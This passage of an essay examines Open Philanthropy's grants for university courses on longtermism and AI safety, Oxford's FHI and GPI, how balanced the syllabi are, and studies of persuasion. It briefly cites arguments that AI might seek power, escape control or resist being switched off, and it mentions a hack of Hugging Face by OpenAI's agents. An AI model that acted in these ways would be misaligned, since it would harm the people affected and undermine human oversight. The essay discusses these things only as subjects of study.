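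### The budget heading for the Princeton seminar

The foundation's own records give some idea of its aims. Its Princeton grant paid for Adam Elga and Calvin Baker to develop an undergraduate seminar called "Longtermism, existential risk, and the future of humanity". Good Ventures lists the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy describes it in almost the same words but lists it under "global catastrophic risks capacity building".

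Open Philanthropy most likely renamed the budget heading and updated only one of the two pages. The heading for its grants to Chicago's summer fellowship changed in the same way between 2023 and 2024. For the Illinois course, it used what appears to be an intermediate wording, about growing and empowering "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

The budget heading is good evidence of the donor's purpose but weak evidence of what happened in the classroom. Elga and Baker did not write it, and the seminar's readings are a better guide to what they taught. The heading fits poorly with the defence that the money simply paid for a neglected subject, because a student who studied longtermism carefully and rejected it would be a success for the seminar but would do nothing for the growth of the EA community. The newer heading is broader and no longer mentions effective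 altruism, but "capacity" still largely means people who will work on the problem.

The 1915 committee's complaint about false colours would apply if Princeton had agreed to promote longtermism and advertised the course as an ordinary seminar. A donor's private hopes are not enough. Professors accept money every year from funders who hope for a particular result, and the usual safeguard is that the professors do not have to deliver it.

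### Posts that depend on a donor

If Open Philanthropy had disliked Maria's course, she would have lost the chance of another grant but kept her job. Someone in a grant-funded post may lose their job when the grant ends. Universities often use such posts to staff new subjects. Max Lamparth, for example, was a postdoctoral fellow when he created Stanford's introductory course on AI safety.

A donor may be able to influence people in such posts without giving instructions. A researcher whose contract ends in 18 months will wonder what the next funder wants to hear. Carla Zoe Cremer described this fear. She had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the best-documented case of a university centre that came to depend on Open Philanthropy.

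The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and it did much to establish existential risk and AI safety as academic subjects. Its staff had no teaching duties, but it reached students through a summer programme for undergraduates, a two-year scheme for young researchers, and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students whose work fitted the institute's main interests.

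In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, explains how the institute's funding changed. Until 2016, about 60% came from the Oxford Martin School, which the technology entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. The reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20%, and private donors supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy then became the most important funder, granting £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received at the time.

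The smaller funders seem to have had more say over the research. Amlin wanted to know whether relying on the same catastrophe models put all insurers at risk, and FHI researchers worked on that question from 2013 to 2016. In its early years, FHI also took on work that its researchers considered less important, because academic funders would pay for it. By contrast, Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as generous and unrestricted, and the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission".

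This counts in the donor's favour, but the evidence is hard to interpret because FHI and the donor already shared priorities. The same problem arises with instructors who already agree with a donor. FHI never lost interest in catastrophic risks, so the evidence doesn't show how the donor would have responded if it had.

FHI made its researchers less secure by hiring them for two or three years and offering extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg argues that this let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, since Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and that it filtered out careerists. FHI set the policy itself, and there is no sign that a donor asked for it. The policy falls far short of the AAUP's ideal of tenure within seven years, though that standard does not bind British universities. A researcher with about a 30% chance of renewal has a strong reason to agree with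 the director, who has a reason to keep the main donor happy.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. According to the institute's closing notice, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The two sides give different reasons for the closure.

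FHI's people blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom blamed "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reported. He pointed out that most of his researchers by then were not philosophers, though a philosophy faculty was in charge of them.

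The restrictions also stopped some useful work. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a forecasting project from the first wave of Covid-19 that one researcher wanted to extend to the whole world. A philanthropist offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

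Oxford has said much less. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI, whose work researchers elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue. In a separate statement for Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had been more specific with him, saying it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

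The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so most of the evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These problems were small, but they were becoming more frequent, and FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

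Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Sandberg similarly admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics. Ough's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Coefficient, but he reports the complaints about FHI's management as fully as those about Oxford.

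In January 2023, between the hiring freeze and the closure, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended and investigated him. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the scandal cannot have started the dispute, though it probably made it worse.

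The episode is poor evidence that large donors control the universities they fund. Open Philanthropy had given FHI a record £13.3 million, but FHI still could not hire, and much of the money went unspent. FHI also asked the foundation to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. Academic freedom standards exist to prevent donors from intervening in university governance in this way. FHI did not get the autonomy, and former staff told Ough that the university reacted badly to the request.

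The 1915 committee wanted academics, not donors or trustees, to decide academic appointments. At Oxford a faculty did so against the wishes of a donor's favourite institute. But academics can be narrow-minded about colleagues whose work they don't respect. If the faculty closed FHI because its ideas were strange, Bostrom's complaint about conformity would be serious. The University of Oxford's brief statements do not settle whether that was the reason.

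Refusing to expand FHI did not stop the donors' preferred research, either. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Researchers can leave a university that insists on its own hiring rules, and donors can pay them just as easily elsewhere.

### The Global Priorities Institute

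The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which Open Philanthropy also supported, opened in 2018 in the same Oxford philosophy faculty as FHI. By the end of that year it had made longtermism its first research focus. According to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, it had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021 and had grown continuously since it opened. FHI's hiring freeze had started in 2020.

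The faculty evidently had no general objection to longtermism or to Open Philanthropy's money. Ough calls GPI "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand, and GPI's researchers published in leading philosophy journals. This supports the view that FHI's troubles were related more to its methods and management than to its subject or donor.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also closed, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason on its website. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy had recommended two further grants for its operating costs, totalling £2,395,000. Without an explanation from GPI or Oxford, it is unclear whether the money ran out, the university lost interest or the staff decided to stop.

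GPI's publications are better evidence of academic freedom than Paul Edwards's remarks to the Washington Post, because its researchers criticised the donor's central beliefs in their main academic work. David Thorstad, who worked there, published a series of papers against common arguments for longtermism and for alarm about AI. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argued that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason than they suppose to prioritise reducing it. If every century carries a high risk of extinction, humanity would face the same risk in the next century even if it survived this one. In Thorstad's simplest model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one more century of human life, far less than the vast future longtermists have in mind.

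Open Philanthropy was still funding GPI when these papers appeared, so its money helped pay for arguments against its own priorities. A donor that controlled content would have had good reason to prevent that. But GPI existed to study questions that effective altruists care about, so even its strongest critic of longtermism was writing about that subject while he was there.

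## Whether the funded courses are one-sided

Open Philanthropy let the teachers it funded choose the readings, so their syllabi are a good record of those choices. If the grants promoted the donor's worldview, students should have read mostly authors who share it, whereas if the grants only paid for a topic, the required reading should also include the donor's opponents. Optional reading matters less because students often skip it.

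The teachers assigned plenty of objections to longtermism, though few from people who reject the whole approach. They differed far more on AI. Two teams required students to read sceptics, while another assigned no sceptics and invited a member of the donor's staff to speak.

### What the 17 grants paid for

Judging by their titles and descriptions, the courses of the 17 grantees or teams fall into three groups:

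- Eight are about longtermism, effective altruism (EA) or both. The teachers are William D'Alessandro, Adam Elga with Calvin Baker, Jake Nebel, Travis Timmerman, Hugo Viciana with Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, Matti Wilks, Trevor Woolley and Michael Noetel.
- Five are about AI. Mike X Cohen's covers mechanistic interpretability, Daniel Brown's human-AI alignment, Jared Moore's the philosophy of AI, and Federico Faroldi's law and ethics. Ben Levinstein's "Computation and Humanity's Future" combines alignment with other topics in computer science and philosophy.
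- The other four are Michael Specter's pair of courses on existential risk, a forecasting course by Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues, Anna Edmonds's "Practical Ethics" and David Manley's "Changing the World".

The evidence below comes from eight of the 17 courses: four on longtermism, three on AI and one of Specter's. None of the eight is mainly about effective altruism, which is a serious gap. Noetel's free online course on EA could reach far more people than a seminar. Woolley's title, "How to analyze EA causes using the tools of economics", suggests that the course teaches students to apply a method, which gives a teacher less reason to question that method.

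Published syllabi may also be unrepresentative. Teachers did not have to put theirs online, and a teacher with a one-sided reading list had more reason to keep it private.

### Objections to longtermism

Some critics of longtermism accept that we should compare possible futures by their value, but deny that the comparison favours the far future. One of their objections is cluelessness, the claim that we cannot foresee most of the effects of our actions and so cannot tell which action is better in the long run. Another is fanaticism, the worry that longtermists would give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Other critics, such as Alice Crary and Émile Torres, reject the whole approach.

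All four longtermism courses require students to read objections from within the approach. At Princeton, Elga and Baker called their fourth week "Longtermism: for and against". Students read seven sections of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and one section by Emma Curran against it. Curran argues that future people have only weak complaints if we neglect them, because each stands to gain so little.

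That split is uneven, but later weeks partly make up for it. Elga and Baker spent one week on fanaticism and another on cluelessness. Alongside MacAskill's work on how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right, they assigned Elizabeth Harman, who thinks such uncertainty makes no difference to what we ought to do. The course ended with material from supporters, including the closing chapters of Toby Ord's and MacAskill's books and a link to career advice from 80,000 Hours.

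Nebel's *Seminar on Longtermism* listed 13 topics for graduate students at the University of Southern California. It defined longtermism as the idea that, very often, effects on the very far future alone determine what we ought to do. This is a much stronger claim than the one in the foundation's call for courses, and easier to attack. In the main reading on risk, Richard Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently risk-averse effective altruist might have to prefer extinction, since the future could go terribly. The optional readings include work by two philosophers who disagree about whether we may ignore tiny probabilities.

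The critics Nebel assigns are nearly all analytic philosophers working on the same puzzles as the longtermists. In eight of the 13 topics, the main readings include work by Greaves, MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen, Christian Tarsney or Teruji Thomas, all of whom have worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute also offered teachers a ready-made 12-week syllabus, *Global Priorities Research* (2022), which grew out of a course MacAskill and Tarsney taught at Oxford in 2019.

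Open Philanthropy supported that institute, so it may have influenced reading lists more by paying for research than by paying for courses. A philosopher teaching a seminar on longtermism without a grant would probably assign many of the same papers, because they are among the most careful work on the subject. Several also raise problems for longtermism. Tarsney's, for example, is about how hard it is to predict effects over very long periods.

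D'Alessandro's (2022) course *Longtermism*, at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, went furthest in assigning an opponent of the whole approach. He made Torres's "The case against longtermism" one of two main readings for the final session and recommended a reply to it. Earlier in the course, the only required reading on why extinction matters was by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who denies that preventing future people from existing is what would make extinction wrong. Students chose their own paper topics, and master's students had to discuss possible objections to their own arguments to get a top mark.

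EA Funds also paid for a series of talks to accompany D'Alessandro's course. Two of the speakers came from the Global Priorities Institute. Another was Pettigrew, whose talk was called "Should Longtermism Recommend Hastening Human Extinction?", which suggests the series was not meant simply to win converts.

In *PHI 3911 Longtermism* (Timmerman, 2023), undergraduates at Seton Hall University spent four of their first five sessions on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Timmerman then assigned James Lenman's classic paper on cluelessness and an essay on effective altruism by Regina Rini. He also brought in James Stacey Taylor and Samuel Scheffler to argue against longtermism, and students had to submit three questions the night before each visit. Students probably learn more from questioning a critic in person than from skimming the critic's article.

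Timmerman's last class was a debate about which charity would do the most good, after which he would donate $3,000 to the winning charity. Students had to accept effective altruism's question, though they could disagree about the answer. A student who agreed with Crary that we cannot add up good in this way could take part only by setting that objection aside. D'Alessandro, Nebel and Timmerman assigned nothing by Crary.

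### How the courses teach AI risk

Nebel and Timmerman taught no session on AI. D'Alessandro gave it one session of ten, with two chapters of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the required reading. The clearest sceptics, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two different ideas of intelligence, but their work was only recommended reading.

Elga and Baker's week on AI is a better model. Students read Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power and escape human control. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, but the core reading also included an essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that questions whether avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority. The optional reading included David Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" and Carlsmith's response to it.

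Kevin Esvelt and Michael Specter's course at MIT has the closest known ties to the donor. Specter received $85,000 in November 2021 to teach it with Esvelt and to develop a seminar for science journalists, according to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support* (2021). The $110,000 grant of 2022 was for the same two courses, and Good Ventures' *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT (2023)* (2023) records another $60,000 in September 2023. The three grants total $255,000, which puts the likely cost of the whole programme closer to $850,000 than to $700,000. Esvelt also led a laboratory that the foundation supported, according to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Course development grants*.

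Esvelt and Specter (2024) invited Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy to be the guest for the class on AI in *Safeguarding the Future*. One of the six required readings was by Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former co-chief executive, and none was by a well-known sceptic of AI risk. One reading covers a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI will overtake people, but both think it could be disastrous. The following year, Esvelt and Specter planned to have Cotra back. They replaced two readings with essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, but still assigned nothing by a well-known sceptic.

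There is no sign that the foundation asked for any of this. Cotra is known for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, and a teacher might have invited her anyway. The course also spent a class on surveillance, including how AI could help governments control people. But on the subject the donor cares about most, students heard from the donor's staff and read nobody who disagreed. Even one sceptical article would have made the teaching much more balanced.

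**Moore's course at the University of Washington.** Most of the 19 classes in Moore's (2023) undergraduate course, *Philosophy of AI*, were about how minds and machines work. For a class on forecasting near the end, students had to read five pages by Yudkowsky, "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and an article by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who complain that an open letter about "sci-fi AI dangers" ignores the real risks. For the next class, they read Kate Crawford on the hidden harm AI does to people and the environment.

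Moore made the readings by Torres and Ord optional, so students could skip both sides of the argument about longtermism. Moore's notes on the readings lean towards the sceptics. In one, Moore credits Yudkowsky with "honest points" but says they depend on very long timescales and optimistic assumptions.

Kapoor and Narayanan's article came out in 2023, after Moore's grant of July 2022, so the foundation cannot have seen it in the application. This is good evidence that teachers could change their readings freely. It is weaker evidence that the foundation seeks out critics, since Moore's was also the smallest of the known course grants.

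Brown's technical course at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, is mostly about how AI systems can learn what people want, for example by watching them or asking which of two results they prefer. Brown gave existential risk one class out of about 26, with one reading, a survey of catastrophic risks. Ethics also got one class and one reading.

Balance matters less here, because a student can learn these methods without any view on extinction. Brown also had students discuss research papers in assigned roles, such as a peer reviewer looking for flaws or a "hacker". The grant did not create the course, which Brown had already taught in autumn 2022, a year before the funding.

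*Law, Ethics and AI*, a course at the University of Pavia (Faroldi, 2023), covered alignment, bias, the European Union's planned AI law and the moral status of machines. Its reading list includes two authors worried about advanced AI, Stuart Russell and Richard Ngo, but nobody known for arguing that such worries are mistaken. However, the list is weak evidence of what was taught in class, because it was for students who missed more than a quarter of the classes. Other students used slides and selected papers.

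Good Ventures lists Faroldi's grant under the same EA community heading as the Princeton grant, but a law and ethics course that ended in a multiple-choice test seems poorly suited to building a movement.

### Similar courses without a grant

If the money made courses one-sided, similar courses outside the programme should be more balanced. Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* lists 14 courses, and only Esvelt and Specter's belongs to a grantee of the programme, so there are several to compare.

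At Yale in spring 2021, Shelly Kagan taught a seminar called "Ethics and the Future". Students began with four chapters of Ord's *The Precipice* and then read about 140 pages on "the basic case for longtermism", all by its supporters. The course later covered objections thoroughly, with separate sections on cluelessness, tiny probabilities and moral duties that do not depend on consequences. The final readings were about what to do if longtermism persuades you, and Kagan recommended 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems. The course assigned much the same authors and the same kind of critics as the Princeton seminar, and it gave the same career advice.

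Jeff Sanford Russell taught *The End of the World* (2021) to first-year students at the University of Southern California that same spring. They read Ord, Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill, along with short stories and some psychology. Russell had them write one short essay analysing Ord's argument and another presenting an objection to an argument for longtermism. The second essay required every student to make the critics' case at least once, which a reading list alone cannot guarantee.

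*Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2021), a course at the University of Chicago, devoted one of its nine classes to the "Revolt of the Machines". Others covered nuclear war, climate change and inequality. The guest for the AI class was Stuart Russell, who also wrote two of its four readings, including "Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong". The other two were by Ord and Max Tegmark, who also worry about superintelligent AI. Open Philanthropy's first grant for Daniel Holz's summer fellowship came a year later, so that money cannot explain the choice of guest and readings.

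| Teachers | Course grant | Sceptics in required reading | Sceptics elsewhere | Treatment of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga and Baker | Yes | Curran, Lenman; Lazar and colleagues on AI | Thorstad (optional) | One week of 11, with both sides |
| Nebel | Yes | Pettigrew, Tarsney | Optional papers | No session |
| D'Alessandro | Yes | Torres, Finneron-Burns | Müller and Cannon (optional) | One session of ten; only Bostrom required |
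| Timmerman | Yes | Lenman, Rini | Taylor and Scheffler (guests) | No session |
| Esvelt and Specter | Yes | None on AI | None on AI | One class of 13, with a guest from the donor |
| Moore | Yes | Brooks, Kapoor and Narayanan, Crawford | Torres (optional) | Three classes of 19, with both sides |
| Brown | Yes | None on AI risk | None listed | One class of about 26, with one reading |
| Faroldi | Yes | None on AI risk | None listed | One topic among several |
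| Kagan | No | Lenman | Optional papers | Chapters by Ord, as background |
| Jeff Russell | No | Greaves, on cluelessness | Students write an objection | No session |
| Holz and Evans | No | None on AI | None on AI | One class of nine, with a worried guest |

Grants are not clearly linked to one-sided courses. The Chicago class on AI was about as one-sided as the one at MIT, and the two classes with the most prominent sceptics, at Princeton and Washington, were both part of funded courses. The subject and the teacher seem to matter more than the grant.

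The comparison favours the funded courses, however, because the other three all date from spring 2021, when the public argument over AI risk had barely begun. Two of the sceptical pieces in the funded courses, by Kapoor and Narayanan and by Lazar and colleagues, came out in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. Comparing courses from the same year would be fairer, but there were few to choose from. *About This Course* (2024) reports its instructor's belief that this was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course.

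The other courses are not fully independent of the donor's influence either. Open Philanthropy named Jeff Russell's course as one it would have been excited to fund, so its resemblance to the funded courses is hardly surprising. Stuart Russell, the Chicago guest, led a research centre that the foundation supported. If donors have influenced the whole field, as critics argue, then a course without a grant will draw on the same authors, and a comparison like this one cannot detect that influence.

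Technical courses are just as similar. Neither UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* nor Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is on the foundation's list of grantees. The UMass course covers many of the same methods as Brown's and avoids "any particular definition of alignment". Students in the Stanford course start from the premise that AI much smarter than people is plausible within a couple of decades. They then consider why anyone would expect such an AI to disobey and why its operator could not just switch it off, both questions a sceptic would raise.

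Teachers without donor funding can also hope to recruit students into the field. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, which describes another course not on the list, says "it'd be great" if some students took up AI safety research as a career.

### Whether AI ethics courses are more balanced

Critics who want more AI ethics in safety courses should also accept being asked whether ethics courses cover enough AI safety. In 2020, Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard examined 115 syllabi from university courses on technology ethics and found that their content varied widely. Their study predates ChatGPT and is now mostly of historical interest, but it is a reason not to treat any handful of courses as typical.

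Some AI ethics teachers assign readings from the AI safety side. LaCroix (2021) opened a course on the ethics of AI with Stuart Russell's chapter "If We Succeed", about the consequences of building very capable AI. The University of Milan's *Ai, Ethics and Law* has a module on value alignment that includes Bostrom, after weeks on moral agency and responsibility. Another Milan course of the same name introduces students to unfair algorithms, explainability and trust.

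Brown and Moore do roughly the same in the opposite direction. Teachers in each field include some of the other's best-known authors but mostly teach what they know. Students don't become well informed about AI safety by reading Bostrom for a week in Milan, or experts on discrimination by taking a single class on ethics in Utah.

Some one-sidedness is harmless if students know to expect it. The University of Illinois has offered a computer science course called Cyber Dystopia, which concentrates on the downsides of technology, from surveillance to the "fate of humanity". Students can tell from the title that the course will be gloomy. Students who sign up for "Safeguarding the Future" have less warning that its class on AI will leave out the sceptics.

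### What balance would mean

Equal time is a poor standard for balance. A medical school should not give half its lectures on vaccines to people who think vaccines cause autism, because the evidence has settled that question. No comparable evidence settles whether AI could cause human extinction, and informed people disagree.

A teacher might instead divide the time in proportion to expert opinion, but the result would depend on who counts as an expert. AI safety researchers, other computer scientists, philosophers and sociologists would give very different answers, and most of them have no special skill at predicting technology that does not yet exist. This standard would also favour donors who spend heavily on field-building. If a foundation trains a thousand new AI safety researchers, expert opinion will shift towards its view even though the evidence has not changed.

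Under a more workable standard, students would have to read the best opponent of each of the course's main claims, in the opponent's own words, and could get an A by agreeing with that opponent. Elga and Baker meet the first half on both longtermism and AI, and Moore meets it on AI. D'Alessandro meets it on longtermism but not on AI, where his best sceptical readings were optional. Esvelt and Specter do not meet it on AI. Brown could meet it by adding one sceptical paper to the class on existential risk.

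Syllabi show much less about the second half, or about what teachers said in class. D'Alessandro might have spent 90 minutes taking Torres's article seriously or ten minutes dismissing it. Open Philanthropy is better placed to know, because grantees had to report to it after each course. It could ask teachers for permission to publish the exams and paper assignments they sent in, which would show whether students had to defend a view or only understand it.

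Crary's objection is harder to satisfy. If population ethics rests on a mistake, as she believes, students who spend ten weeks on objections from within the field may wrongly think they have heard both sides. A philosophy teacher could reasonably reply that students cannot judge an approach until they have seen how it works. That justifies assigning Crary late in the term, but not leaving her out.

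## Whether courses and clubs change what students believe and do

A one-sided reading list does more harm if students tend to believe what they read. Critics who speak of indoctrination assume that they do, and donors who fund teaching to get more people into AI safety make a similar assumption. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of a university course on AI safety. The closest evidence comes from philosophy classes about eating meat.

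### A week on the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether ordinary philosophy teaching changes what students do outside the classroom. Peter Singer, the effective altruist, expected that it would. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because his earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

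The study covered 1,332 students in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute film advocating vegetarianism. They had no assigned reading on the other side, though the assistants raised objections in class.

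About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheap meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The drop seems to have come mostly from students eating a little less meat, as the receipts showed only one clear convert to vegetarianism.

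These are large effects for a week's teaching, but students were assigned to groups only partly at random. In spring, the researchers opened places in paired groups gradually, so which group most students joined was largely down to chance. They could not do this in autumn. The assistants also chose which topic to teach, and all who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. A separate test with $10 meal vouchers found no difference between the groups, although students used only a third of the vouchers. Students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought, so the argument itself may not explain the change in their diet.

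The charity groups are closer to the present dispute because they spent a week on one of the ideas behind effective altruism. They read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were less likely than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or understood better how much following it would require of them.

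*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) reports a 2019 repeat of the meat experiment by the same researchers, with 730 students. This time every group studied meat. Among the 518 students who answered both questionnaires, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Receipts for 113 students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%. That share barely changed among 226 students who were not taking the courses.

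Half of the groups in the follow-up watched the film in class. The film had no detectable effect on their opinions, but their meat purchases fell further than those of the other groups. The assistants' own habits also seem to have mattered. When the assistant disclosed being vegetarian, 31% of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, compared with 20% when the assistant disclosed eating meat. Opinions still shifted in the groups whose assistant ate meat. If AI safety courses work similarly, a teacher's known commitment to the field could influence students even with a balanced reading list.

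It is unclear how long such changes last. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from collecting data for a year or more. They describe a similar study by Jalil and colleagues of 215 students at Occidental College, in which teaching about meat's effects on health and the climate reduced the share of meat purchases from about 58% to 54%. By the end of the year, the share had returned to roughly its earlier level. The psychologist Nina Strohminger had warned in Scientific American that the effect in the first Riverside study might be as easy to reverse as it was to produce.

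The Riverside researchers chose meat partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree, and because students can act on their conclusions at the next meal. Experts disagree much more about AI risk, and changing careers is much harder than changing what you eat. The effect on opinions could well carry over to an AI safety course, especially one that lasts a whole term, but the effect on behaviour is less likely to.

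### Experiments with arguments about AI risk

Brief exposure to warnings about AI seems to change opinions slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the existential risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

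Hoes and Gilardi also tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk seemed to expect present harms to have less impact, but a larger experiment did not confirm this. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about discrimination or job losses. It is weaker evidence about how a term spent studying existential risk affects a student, or how a foundation divides a fixed budget.

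People who already know the subject are harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None clearly changed the experts' beliefs. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

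Longer exposure to arguments about AI risk may not change beliefs much either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. After the groups studied each other's arguments, their beliefs changed so little that the journalist Dylan Matthews ruled out unfamiliarity with the other side as the cause of the disagreement.

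Newcomers are the most likely to take an introductory course, and they seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from about 51% to 57%.

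Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The groups were small, and there was no control group. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards, 96% agreed. If the organisers had surveyed people only at the end, the talk would have looked extremely persuasive.

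Counterarguments may greatly affect how worried students become about AI. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises an informal survey of about 570 people. When participants saw only arguments for AI risk, their estimates of the danger rose by 1.3% on average. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. If students react similarly, a class that assigns no sceptical readings will probably leave them more worried than a class that includes some.

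How the danger is presented also matters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Replacing those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents made the message much more persuasive. Students who hear about extinction at a club's first meeting and come back for more are therefore probably unusual to begin with.

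Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds tend to find bigger effects. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. Asking for an estimate before and after, as Kestin and Soares did, is safer because people can easily say they have changed their minds even when their estimates would be the same.

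### What the programmes report about their graduates

AI safety programmes publish more about their graduates' careers than about their beliefs. The most detailed figures come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, about an online course that used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. It estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, it checked again using a survey and online information, and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time.

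Of the 105 new entrants, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted a career in AI safety. BlueDot says only that the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

Even that estimate depends on guesswork, because ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. BlueDot could have compared them with the 108 applicants it turned down, but it reported nothing about those applicants' careers. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because BlueDot presumably rejected the applicants it thought less promising.

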